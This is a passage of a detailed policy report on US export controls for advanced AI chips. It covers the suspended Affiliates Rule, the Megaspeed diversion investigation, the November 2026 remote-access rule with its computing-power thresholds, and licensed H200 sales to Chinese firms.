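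The rule might not have covered Inspur's subsidiaries even if it had existed in 2023. BIS called the six companies subsidiaries in its notice but did not state how much of each the parent owned. The main server company trades on the Shenzhen stock exchange, and a parent can often control a publicly traded company with much less than half of its shares.

### Suspended in a bargain over minerals

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. In October 2025, China broadened its export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of the month, and the two governments then agreed to suspend both measures. National Law Review reported that China would also issue general licenses for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users.

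BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) put the American side of the deal into the regulations. It suspended all of the Affiliates Rule's changes to the EAR from November 10, 2025 to November 9, 2026, and provided for them to return automatically on November 10, 2026.

On November 9, 2026, BIS published another final rule (91 Fed. Reg. 70789), which extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule through January 10, 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) adds that BIS did not repeal or revise the Affiliates Rule, which will take effect again after that date unless BIS acts again.

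Under the old standard, which applies in early December 2026, a legally separate foreign subsidiary does not come under the Entity List just because a listed company owns it. The seller must still check the other rules, including the headquarters test for advanced chips. The Treasury's 50 percent rule for sanctions also remains in force.

The US-China trade truce also expires on January 10, along with China's pause on its additional rare earth controls, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China has separately suspended its ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until January 27. It has strong leverage because it produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which is used in semiconductors. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*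 (2026) reports that the two governments are negotiating a longer truce, so a third suspension is quite possible.

### What an ownership rule would and would not catch

The best argument for the Affiliates Rule is speed. A company can register a new subsidiary in days, while BIS has to discover the subsidiary, gather facts, get a committee vote and publish a notice to list it. An ownership rule covers the subsidiary from its first day. It also makes the seller responsible for finding out who owns the customer, and the seller can refuse to ship until the customer explains.

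For advanced AI chips, however, the Affiliates Rule adds less, because the headquarters test already covers a Chinese company's subsidiaries abroad, whether or not the parent is on the Entity List. The rule would matter more for less advanced goods, such as the ordinary processors that Inspur's subsidiaries could buy after 2023, and for listed companies based outside China. While the rule is suspended, a company such as Megaspeed could set up a new subsidiary in Malaysia that BIS would have to find and list separately.

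A listed company could avoid the rule by cutting its stake in a subsidiary to 49 percent while keeping control through board seats or contracts. Because the rule is based on ownership, BIS would still have to list the subsidiary by name. The rule also covers only companies below a listed party in the ownership chain, not its sister companies. If Shandong province owned both Inspur and another server maker, the other company would not be covered, because the province isn't on the list. And the rule excludes American companies, so it would not apply to Aivres.

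The burden would fall most heavily on sellers trying to obey. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, points out that no screening tool has complete ownership data, and asks whether BIS would penalize a company that used a good tool and still missed a listed owner. Under strict liability, BIS could. BIS acknowledged that ownership can be hard to establish, especially when a listed company is privately held, but argued that many exporters already do this work to comply with Treasury sanctions. That is a fair point about large exporters, but small ones are more likely to have relied on checking names.

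The rule could also restrict affiliates that pose no real risk. An affiliate can ask the End-User Review Committee for an exemption, but granting one means changing its owner's entry on the list. That ordinarily requires a unanimous vote, so one department could keep a harmless joint venture under restrictions.

BIS could keep most of the rule's benefit with less burden by publishing the affiliates it knows about, as it said it might, and by giving a defense to sellers who made a documented, reasonable effort to trace the others. Repeated short suspensions are a poor substitute because blacklisted companies have had fourteen months to rearrange their shareholdings, while exporters have had to prepare for a rule that may be traded away again.

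### What Chinese procurement notices show

Trade records can show that a server entered China, but often not who uses it. Chinese procurement notices can help identify the user because the buyer usually publishes them. A public university typically posts a tender describing the equipment it needs, the intended use and the budget. After it chooses a supplier, it posts the supplier's name and the price. If a tender specifies an A100, anyone who finds it can see which institution wants the chip.

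C4ADS examined notices and contracts from July 1, 2025 to January 15, 2026, and found at least 56 restricted chips, enough to fill seven eight-chip servers. The chips were worth 11.9 million renminbi ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 each. The buyers were universities and research institutes in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing.

C4ADS then used corporate records to look up the suppliers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, ordered four A100s for a communications management platform. Its supplier was Unigroup Guoxin, a state-linked technology group's subsidiary that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor in June 2026. C4ADS found that regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products handled many of these sales.

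The chips are easy to overlook because buyers often bundle them into large orders. Peking University's health science center, for example, bought a controlled Nvidia network switch, Dell storage and a Huawei server in a single lot for a hospital AI system. The title of such a contract may mention only the hospital project, so a researcher has to read the equipment list.

These notices are good evidence of demand but weaker evidence of smuggling. In one of C4ADS's examples, Shanghai Maritime University had issued a tender for two A800s but had not yet awarded a contract. The A800 is a version of the A100 with slower chip-to-chip links, which Nvidia could lawfully sell in China until October 2023, and a reseller might still have had some in stock. Even an A100 could have arrived before October 2022, and a notice would not normally include the date of import.

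The military connections also vary. C4ADS describes Peking University's ties to the defense industry as indirect. Shanghai Maritime University has supplied a ship design institute belonging to China's state-owned shipbuilder, but it wanted these chips to control a container terminal remotely. Links like these would not necessarily make a university a military end user. The US government made a more direct case against the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which BIS listed in March 2025 for developing AI models and advanced chips for defense purposes.

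As it did with its customs data, C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, so the real number is almost certainly higher than 56. A laboratory doing secret military work is unlikely to publicize its purchases, and other buyers could stop naming chip models now that American researchers are reading their notices. The New York Times reports that C4ADS also found universities, some with ties to defense research, seeking and sometimes obtaining servers from Maginfra and Inspur that contained advanced chips.

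### Resales inside China

A reseller in Xiamen that sells an A100 to a local university is making an in-country transfer, which needs a BIS license just as the original shipment did. If the university is on the Entity List, that listing also restricts the sale.

In practice, BIS can do very little about the sale. No American company takes part in it, nobody files an export declaration, and the reseller has no reason to ask for a license that BIS would probably refuse. US officials cannot inspect a Chinese campus without the Chinese government's cooperation. BIS could add the reseller to the Entity List, but a small company that buys all its chips from other Chinese traders would lose little, and its owner could start again under another name.

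BIS has a better chance of enforcing its rules against the company that sent the chip into China, especially if that company does business in the United States or depends on American suppliers. A procurement notice doesn't usually identify that company. The university's supplier may have bought the chip from a trader who bought it from another trader.

A chip's serial number could connect its final buyer to its first. Nvidia and the server builders should be able to match the number to the first customer, and investigators could follow the sales from there. But a university normally publishes its tender before it receives any equipment, so the notice can give the model and price but not the serial number, which would have to come from somebody with access to the delivered server.

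## Megaspeed and the rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without bringing them into China by renting servers in Malaysia or Indonesia and using them over the internet. Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out such servers, became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg. US investigators suspect that it also diverted chips to China. Neither the United States nor Singapore has announced charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

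News reports often treat two accusations as one. The first is that chips went to China, which would have required a license. The second is that Chinese companies used chips that stayed in Southeast Asia. Lawyers disagree about whether that use required a license before November 2026.

### 136,000 chips bought, 86,000 counted

Between 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 processors, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia catalogued servers at Megaspeed's sites containing the equivalent of about 86,000 processors. That leaves about 50,000, or 37 percent, without a public explanation.

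A gap that large is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that 50,000 chips are in China. Some could have been in warehouses or at sites Nvidia did not visit. The import total comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data stoking China diversion concerns*, which summarizes Bloomberg's report. A server that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia could be counted twice, unless whoever compiled the total removed duplicates.

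The same summary reports that more than half of the imports were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell line, but that Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips on their visits. If "more than half" refers to the number of chips, fewer than 68,000 were older models, so Nvidia could not have counted 86,000 chips with only a few thousand Blackwells among them. The figures are consistent if "more than half" refers to value, or if Nvidia made its counts at different times. Epoch AI assumes that about 80 percent of the missing chips were Blackwells.

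US officials also noticed a mismatch between Megaspeed's imports and the capacity of its disclosed data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. Electricity records could help explain it, because even at an H100's 700 watts each, 50,000 working chips would draw 35 megawatts before cooling, and a utility would bill for that power. Epoch AI's range for the number of chips that Megaspeed may have diverted starts at zero, which is sensible because the allegation is inferred from the gap between imports and disclosed capacity.

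### Who controls Megaspeed?

If Megaspeed's ultimate parent company were headquartered in China, the headquarters test would have applied to its purchases from November 2023 on, even if every server stayed in Malaysia.

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* reports that the company took its present name in March 2023, when Huang Le Limited became its owner, and that a newly formed company called Swiftdata took full ownership that November. Singapore's company register lists a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong, as the only director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata. C4ADS found a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China, but this finding does not identify a Chinese parent.

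It is also unclear who ran the company. Alice Huang was a director only from March to November 2023, but Singapore's home affairs ministry describes her as chief executive, chairperson and a key controller at the time of its 2025 investigation. The police concluded that she had given them inaccurate information to downplay her role. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

Proof that somebody in China controlled Megaspeed would not by itself settle the license question, because an individual owner isn't a parent company.

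### From a records request to the Entity List

The Commerce and Justice departments published a joint account of their investigation on November 16, 2026. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) goes through it. With Singapore's own inquiry and the later blacklisting added, the sequence was:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity |
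| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs service start their own investigation |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspect Megaspeed in person and interview its chief executive |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| November 23, 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List |

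After the on-site check, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation, though the joint account does not say when.

Seventeen months passed between Nvidia's sales stop and the blacklisting. An Entity List designation binds every seller, while Nvidia's list is a company policy. The difference could matter a lot here because Megaspeed did not buy only from Nvidia. According to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, its Malaysian subsidiary bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products, mostly from the US branch of a blacklisted Chinese company. Epoch AI identifies Megaspeed's suppliers as Nvidia and Aivres, the American subsidiary of Inspur.

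Megaspeed kept buying chips after the sales stop, says Chris McGuire, according to *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) on RedState, a partisan conservative site. He also asks whether the stop covered two affiliates, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. The customs records reportedly show another batch of Blackwell chips arriving in late 2025, which gives his claim some support, but they don't establish that Nvidia sold that batch or knew about the sale.

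Officials have given different explanations for the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed blacklisted for months but that "Commerce has the pen". President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. If all four agencies sat on the End-User Review Committee, they had the votes to list Megaspeed, and the delay came from Commerce's control over the process, as Bessent implied.

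BIS said it listed the seven companies because of a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced computing products. The listing is not a finding that diversion took place. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* notes that BIS did not specify the products or the intended recipients. Sellers now need a license to send the companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review license applications with a presumption of denial.

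### What the companies say

Megaspeed calls itself a "legitimate and lawful business" and says media reports contain claims without verifiable evidence, according to Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China*. On November 12, 2026, it announced that it had hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its processors and check its compliance with export rules. The company could best answer the first accusation with a list of serial numbers and locations, particularly if it let outsiders check a sample.

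Nvidia counted servers, shared inventory details with US officials and stopped selling. RedState reports that Nvidia's top lawyer also contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025, after they had declined a meeting. The joint account from Commerce and Justice does not explain why Nvidia stopped its sales, so the decision is weak evidence of what Nvidia believed.

MSFusion, another blacklisted company, is developing a data center in Malaysia. It denies any "equity relationship" with Megaspeed, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed*. Corporate records show that a Cayman Islands company owns MSFusion, but that MSFusion shares a director with Megaspeed and a company secretary and registered address with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries. Alibaba owns Apex Enterprise Solutions, which is also blacklisted and had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. Alibaba called Apex's listing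 "erroneous" and said the firm had never diverted restricted chips, according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*. Apex reportedly obtains computing capacity in Southeast Asia for Alibaba, which is different from shipping chips to China.

Singapore has been looking for false declarations in the purchase of servers, as in its case against the Aperia officers. Its authorities found too little evidence to establish that Alice Huang had committed this offense, citing the limited information they had received from the United States and elsewhere. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

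Malaysia has its own reason to look for the servers. Its trade ministry says Speedmatrix, a tenant at Malaysian data centers, may import chips but not export them. If any of Speedmatrix's servers left the country, Malaysian officials could act without interpreting US law.

### What BIS used to say about rented computing

Even if Megaspeed's inventory showed that every missing chip was in a Malaysian data center, the second accusation would remain, because Chinese companies may have been using the chips there.

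For most of the cloud industry's history, BIS's position seemed to favor the data centers. In January 2009, it advised that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. BIS reasoned that the provider ships the user no goods and transmits no software or technology. It took the same approach to programs that foreign customers could use on an American server but could not download.

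That advice covered the service but did not settle whether someone selling chips to the data center might need a license because of who it would serve. BIS's defense of its new rule depends on that distinction between the service and the chip sale.

BIS addressed part of the question on May 13, 2025, in a policy statement about chips used to train AI models. It said a license might be needed in three situations: someone ships chips to a cloud company that will train a model for a customer headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau, a cloud company begins such training with chips it already has, or an American supports the training. Each situation required knowledge that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A cloud company could reasonably infer that it needed no license to train a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer, although BIS did not say so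 outright.

Representative Michael Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act to let BIS restrict foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology through the cloud. He told Congress that physical export controls did not apply to remote access. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill. The House passed it in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

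Meanwhile, the business grew. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, which cites Nikkei Asia. Even half the projected share would make renting a major source of computing power for Chinese companies.

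### What § 744.24 requires

The Remote Access Rule added § 744.24 to the EAR on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced computing chips if someone knows they are destined for a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for companies headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered there. The rule also covers servers and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

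The rule applies to data centers in every foreign country, and WilmerHale notes that it has no exception for those run by American companies. It does not cover data centers inside the United States, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering § 744.24, but renting them from the same American company in Japan would trigger it. The US government can investigate a data center in Virginia much more easily than one abroad, though.

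"Knowledge" has its usual meaning, but sellers can't rely only on what a customer says, even if nothing looks suspicious. BIS expects the seller to obtain information about the data center's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. The seller must keep records of this information and be able to give them to BIS. If the data center can't or won't answer, BIS presumes the seller has knowledge unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

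Sellers therefore have to learn who their customers' customers are, and sometimes whom those customers serve. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's explanation that computing power is "for" a Chinese company if another customer uses it to train a model for that company, or to provide it with models. Read literally, this could cover a Singapore startup that trains a model on 1,000 rented H100s and supplies it to a bank in Shanghai. The operator of the data center might not know about the bank.

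No license exceptions are available, and the license requirement still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made machine, however small their share of the machine's value. BIS will review applications case by case.

### Converting 12 million TPP into chips

The data center's aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips that serve covered companies. At 15,832 TPP per H100, a data center can provide 757 of them to Chinese companies and stay below the threshold, and the 758th puts it over. National Law Review makes the same calculation for newer hardware:

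| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The threshold is low for a data center. At 700 watts each, 758 H100s draw about 0.53 megawatts, about 5% of the 10 megawatts at which BIS told sellers in 2025 to examine a site more closely.

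TPP measures speed, not the amount of work done. On its face, the rule treats 1,000 H100s rented for a weekend the same as 1,000 rented for a year, though the year's rental provides about 180 times as much computing. Access is easier to check than chip-hours, but a limit on chip-hours would better reflect how much training a customer can do.

### Two sites with 400 chips each

BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" so that an operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing its chips among several buildings. Data centers are linked if they are connected, even if only digitally, so that they can share resources and workloads as one system.

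Take an operator with 400 H100s in Tokyo and 400 in Osaka. Japan is useful for the example because an ordinary buyer there needs no license for these chips. Each site has:

400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP

Together they have 12,665,600. The result depends on the network and the customers:

| Arrangement | TPP that counts | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sites, all chips rented to Chinese companies | 6,332,800 at each | No |
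| Linked sites, all chips rented to Chinese companies | 12,665,600 | Yes |
| Linked sites, 757 chips rented to Chinese companies and 43 to Japanese ones | 11,984,824 | No |
| Linked sites, 400 chips rented to a Chinese company and 400 to a Japanese firm training a model for it | 12,665,600 | Yes, on BIS's reading of "for" |

Moving 43 chips to Japanese customers is enough to change the answer. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. This could be lawful if the sites really operate separately. But companies might also be tempted to call sites separate on paper while software moves jobs between them, and a chip seller would struggle to detect this from a customer questionnaire.

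A case marked "No" in the table can still fall under the older rule, § 744.23(a)(3), which has no 12 million TPP minimum. BIS says that rule applies if a single Chinese company rents all 400 chips in Tokyo.

### When the customer changes after delivery

A data center that has no Chinese customers when its servers arrive may gain some a year later. BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer. If the new customers would take the data center above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license, even if it had no part in the original purchase.

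When sellers ship covered chips without a license, § 744.24(e) requires them to notify the recipient that restricted computing services would later need BIS's approval, as Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains. The notice makes it harder for an operator to plead ignorance, but BIS still has to find out if the operator starts providing those services, and the seller may not hear from the customer again until the next order.

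Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, and applying by that date is not enough. If they continue without a license, they "face future export restrictions". The public comment period on the rule closes on January 19, so BIS will have little time to change the deadline in response.

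This part of the rule has a legal problem. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the license would lift. When an operator continues an existing service, nobody ships a chip and the end use doesn't change, so it is hard to see what would count as an in-country transfer. Still, an operator that needs new Nvidia chips every year or two can't easily ignore BIS's threat.

### The exemption for recommender systems

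BIS exempts computing that a data center provides only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, as an online shop or a video app does. The system must be designed and used exclusively for this purpose, and it can't generate new content. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS.

Without the exemption, suppliers might have needed licenses to equip an Indonesian data center that ranks videos for a Chinese app's Indonesian users. BIS says such systems don't pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. A cloud company's ordinary billing records show how much capacity a customer uses, but not what the customer is computing. The exclusivity conditions give BIS a clear violation to cite if it discovers other work, but they don't help BIS discover it.

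A product recommendation system that writes its own descriptions would also fail the test. Chinese retailers may therefore have to split such systems in two, or have the suppliers of their data centers apply for licenses.

### Did the 2023 rule already cover rented chips?

The headquarters test covers chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. BIS maintains that since 2023 the test has applied whenever such a company remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power.

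There is a good textual argument for part of this reading. The 2023 rule uses the word "for" rather than "to", and a shipment can be for someone who never receives it. If an operator in Malaysia buys 5,000 chips because a Chinese company has agreed to rent all of them for five years, it is natural to say the chips are for the Chinese company. That company gets much the same benefit as it would from owning a Malaysian subsidiary, and the rule plainly covered such subsidiaries. The reading also wasn't wholly new in November 2026. In October 2025, The New York Times wrote that serving Chinese customers remotely was not necessarily illegal, but could be unlawful if done on behalf of a Chinese company.

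BIS can also argue that its new rule has a purpose even if the old one already covered rentals. On BIS's reading, the old rule covers a Chinese company that uses more than half of a data center, while § 744.24 adds those that use less than half but still a large amount. That is consistent with BIS's description of the new control as a "logical extension" of existing ones.

Outside lawyers have been much less persuaded. Wiley writes that before the new rule, export controls did not bar data centers from providing remote access to places where shipping the chips would need a license. National Law Review notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing services, and mocks the new interpretation as retroactive. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes a "remote access gap" under the earlier controls, and Jones Day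 also calls it a gap. WilmerHale more cautiously writes that the question had been "less settled".

The critics have the better case on fair warning, mainly because of the 50 percent threshold. A seller reading "for an entity" in 2024 might have worried about a Chinese company renting a whole data center, but could not have known that a 55 percent share needed a license and a 45 percent share did not. BIS's 2009 and 2014 advice, its support for the bill and its May 2025 policy statement all suggested that ordinary commercial rentals were allowed. Even Senator Maria Cantwell, who accuses Commerce of failing to carry out the law, describes overseas data centers as a route left open, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

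For Megaspeed and its suppliers, the answer could matter as much as the missing chips:

| If investigators establish that... | Did the chips need a license before November 19, 2026? |
|---|---|
| Chips went from Malaysia to China | Yes |
| Megaspeed's ultimate parent was headquartered in China | Yes from November 2023, though sellers disputed this for H100-class chips in 2025 and 2026 |
| One Chinese company used more than half of a data center | BIS says yes; several law firms doubt it |
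| Chinese companies each used smaller shares | Generally no, unless another rule applied, such as the controls on military uses |

Alibaba reportedly leased computing power at many of Megaspeed's sites. The public reports don't give Alibaba's share at each site, and under BIS's reading, whether the rule applies depends on that share.

### Can BIS regulate this without a new law?

WilmerHale questions whether BIS's power over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers lets it require a license for a computing service that a foreign company provides from its own building. It sees BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that BIS thought it needed more authority. That inference is fair, but agencies also ask Congress for powers they believe they already have, to avoid a lawsuit.

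BIS has a strong legal basis for regulating new shipments. Its end-use controls have long depended on what a buyer will do with an item, and a sale to a data center with Chinese customers fits that pattern. The seller needs the license because it is exporting chips, so BIS doesn't have to claim that renting them is an export. The legal basis is weaker when the data center changes customers after delivery, though BIS can still rely on its definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change of end use. It is weakest for requiring a license to continue an existing service, because that involves neither a shipment nor a change of end use.

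The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which doesn't help the bureau look confident in it. WilmerHale takes the wording as evidence of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule. The wording doesn't affect the rule's legal force, but officials who didn't want the rule may be slow to enforce it.

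### First reactions

China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised to take necessary measures. Representative John Moolenaar welcomed the rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years.

Southeast Asian governments have been more careful. Singapore began talks with US officials about how the rule would work and said it wanted legitimate companies to keep their access to advanced technology, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. On the day of the blacklisting, Malaysia advised its data centers to cut links with the listed companies. On November 17, shares in two Malaysian companies tied to data center construction, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, fell nearly 20 percent, and YTL Power, an Nvidia partner, lost almost 10 percent. The same rule also introduced the license requirement for shipments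 to Malaysia, so the falls don't show how much investors expected to lose from Chinese tenants alone.

The rule could also encourage chip smuggling. As National Law Review notes, companies had less reason to divert chips to China while they could apparently sell computing power to Chinese customers lawfully. Customers who lose that option may pay more for smuggled chips, which are much harder for the United States to inspect or cut off from support in China than in Johor. But BIS aims to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models, and they can train the same models on a rented cluster as on a smuggled one. Case-by-case licensing would let BIS monitor any rentals it approves.

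Earlier in November, before the rule came out, Nvidia told data center operators that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. If "business" means computing power, that would keep Chinese customers below the 50 percent line in BIS's reading of the 2023 rule. But Nvidia's condition does little for compliance with § 744.24, because a data center with 10,000 H100s could meet it while renting 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the new threshold.

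## Licensed H200 sales: conditions on buyers inside China

While the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was tightening its rules on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad, it was licensing sales of some of the same chips inside China. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added that decision to the EAR on January 15, 2026. Sellers still need a license, but BIS now reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip and the buyer meet certain conditions.

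### Which chips qualify

To qualify under the rule, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth", the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 meets both limits. Its TPP is about 15,800, the same as the H100's, and its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second (Moolenaar 2026). The B200 does not qualify because its TPP is 36,000.

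The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia therefore can't design a new chip to fit just under the ceilings, as it did after October 2022.

### Only exports from the United States

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for re-exports, in-country transfers, and shipments to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

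Nvidia's H200s come from Taiwan but have to pass through the United States on their way to China. The US government collects a 25 percent tariff when they enter, the share of sales that Trump demanded. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that a tariff may avoid the Export Control Reform Act's ban on charging fees for license applications. The detour also helps enforcement, because US customs can inspect the shipments and the exporter has to file a declaration.

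The limit also keeps out middlemen. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur with 500 H200s in a warehouse can't use the new policy to sell them legally to China, and an approved buyer in Shenzhen can't use it to resell its servers to a company across town. Each would need a separate license, which BIS would probably refuse.

Oddly, Tencent can get a license for H200s in Shenzhen, but its Malaysian subsidiary would face a presumption of denial, even though US officials have a much better chance of inspecting a data center in Malaysia than one in Shenzhen.

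Licensed sales also make smuggled chips harder to recognize. Until 2026, an H200 in a Chinese data center was close to proof that somebody had broken US law. Now an investigator needs the chip's serial number and the license records to know whether it arrived legally.

### What the seller has to certify

Two of the conditions protect American customers and do little about diversion. The seller must show that exports to China won't delay any American orders for its advanced chips or take factory capacity away from them. It must also stay under a cap:

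TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% of TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

The count covers one product, from its first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. Suppose Nvidia has shipped 1,000,000 H200s to American customers:

1. Their total is 1,000,000 × 15,832 = 15.83 billion TPP.
2. Half of that is 7.92 billion TPP.
3. Dividing by 15,832 gives 500,000 H200s for China and Macau.

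The cap on licensed H200 sales to China rises as US sales grow. A sale to a US buyer who secretly plans to export the chips would also raise the cap. Alan Hsu of Hao Global told Lenovo that the end user of his first order was in the United States, so those chips were nominally for American use.

Before each shipment leaves the country, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample and confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the deal. The rule doesn't require it to record serial numbers, even though these would help investigators later.

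The remaining conditions concern the buyer:

- The chips may not be for a military or weapons use, or for a military end user. No party on the Entity List may take part in the sale or use the chips remotely.
- The recipient must describe its physical security and how it screens its own customers.
- If the recipient will rent out the chips, the seller must list intended remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there.
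- A recipient that rents out computing may not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. It also may not give a barred party remote access to those models.

The last condition is broad. Read literally, it would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, as Chinese developers often do. A company with a public chatbot would also struggle to know whether an engineer at a blacklisted firm was using it.

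Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that a defender of the rule said at a January 2026 House hearing that BIS would approve no chips for a military end user. But BIS gets much of its information about the end user from the recipient, through a seller that wants the sale.

### 879,868 chips approved

In November 2026, Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the license records under a national-interest exception to the usual confidentiality. Nvidia and AMD had asked to ship 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about 26 percent, by May 11, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026).

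The table combines figures from *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) and Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The last column refers to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

| Buyer | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list when approved? |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | Yes, since January 2025 |
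| ByteDance | About 150,000 | No |
| Didi | 99,780 | No |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | No, added in June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | No, added in June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | No, added in June 2026 |

The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* describes a limit of 75,000 chips per buyer. The limit seems to have applied to each supplier separately, since Tencent and ByteDance each got about 75,000 chips from Nvidia and about as many from AMD.

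The four companies now on the Pentagon's list account for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total. Mast's committee emphasized this figure, but only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved its purchases. Being on the list also doesn't by itself make a company a "military end user" under the EAR. A stronger criticism is that BIS knew about Tencent's listing and approved twice as many chips for it as for Alibaba.

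### How many were delivered

A Commerce Department official told Congress on February 24, 2026, that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). None had shipped by Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

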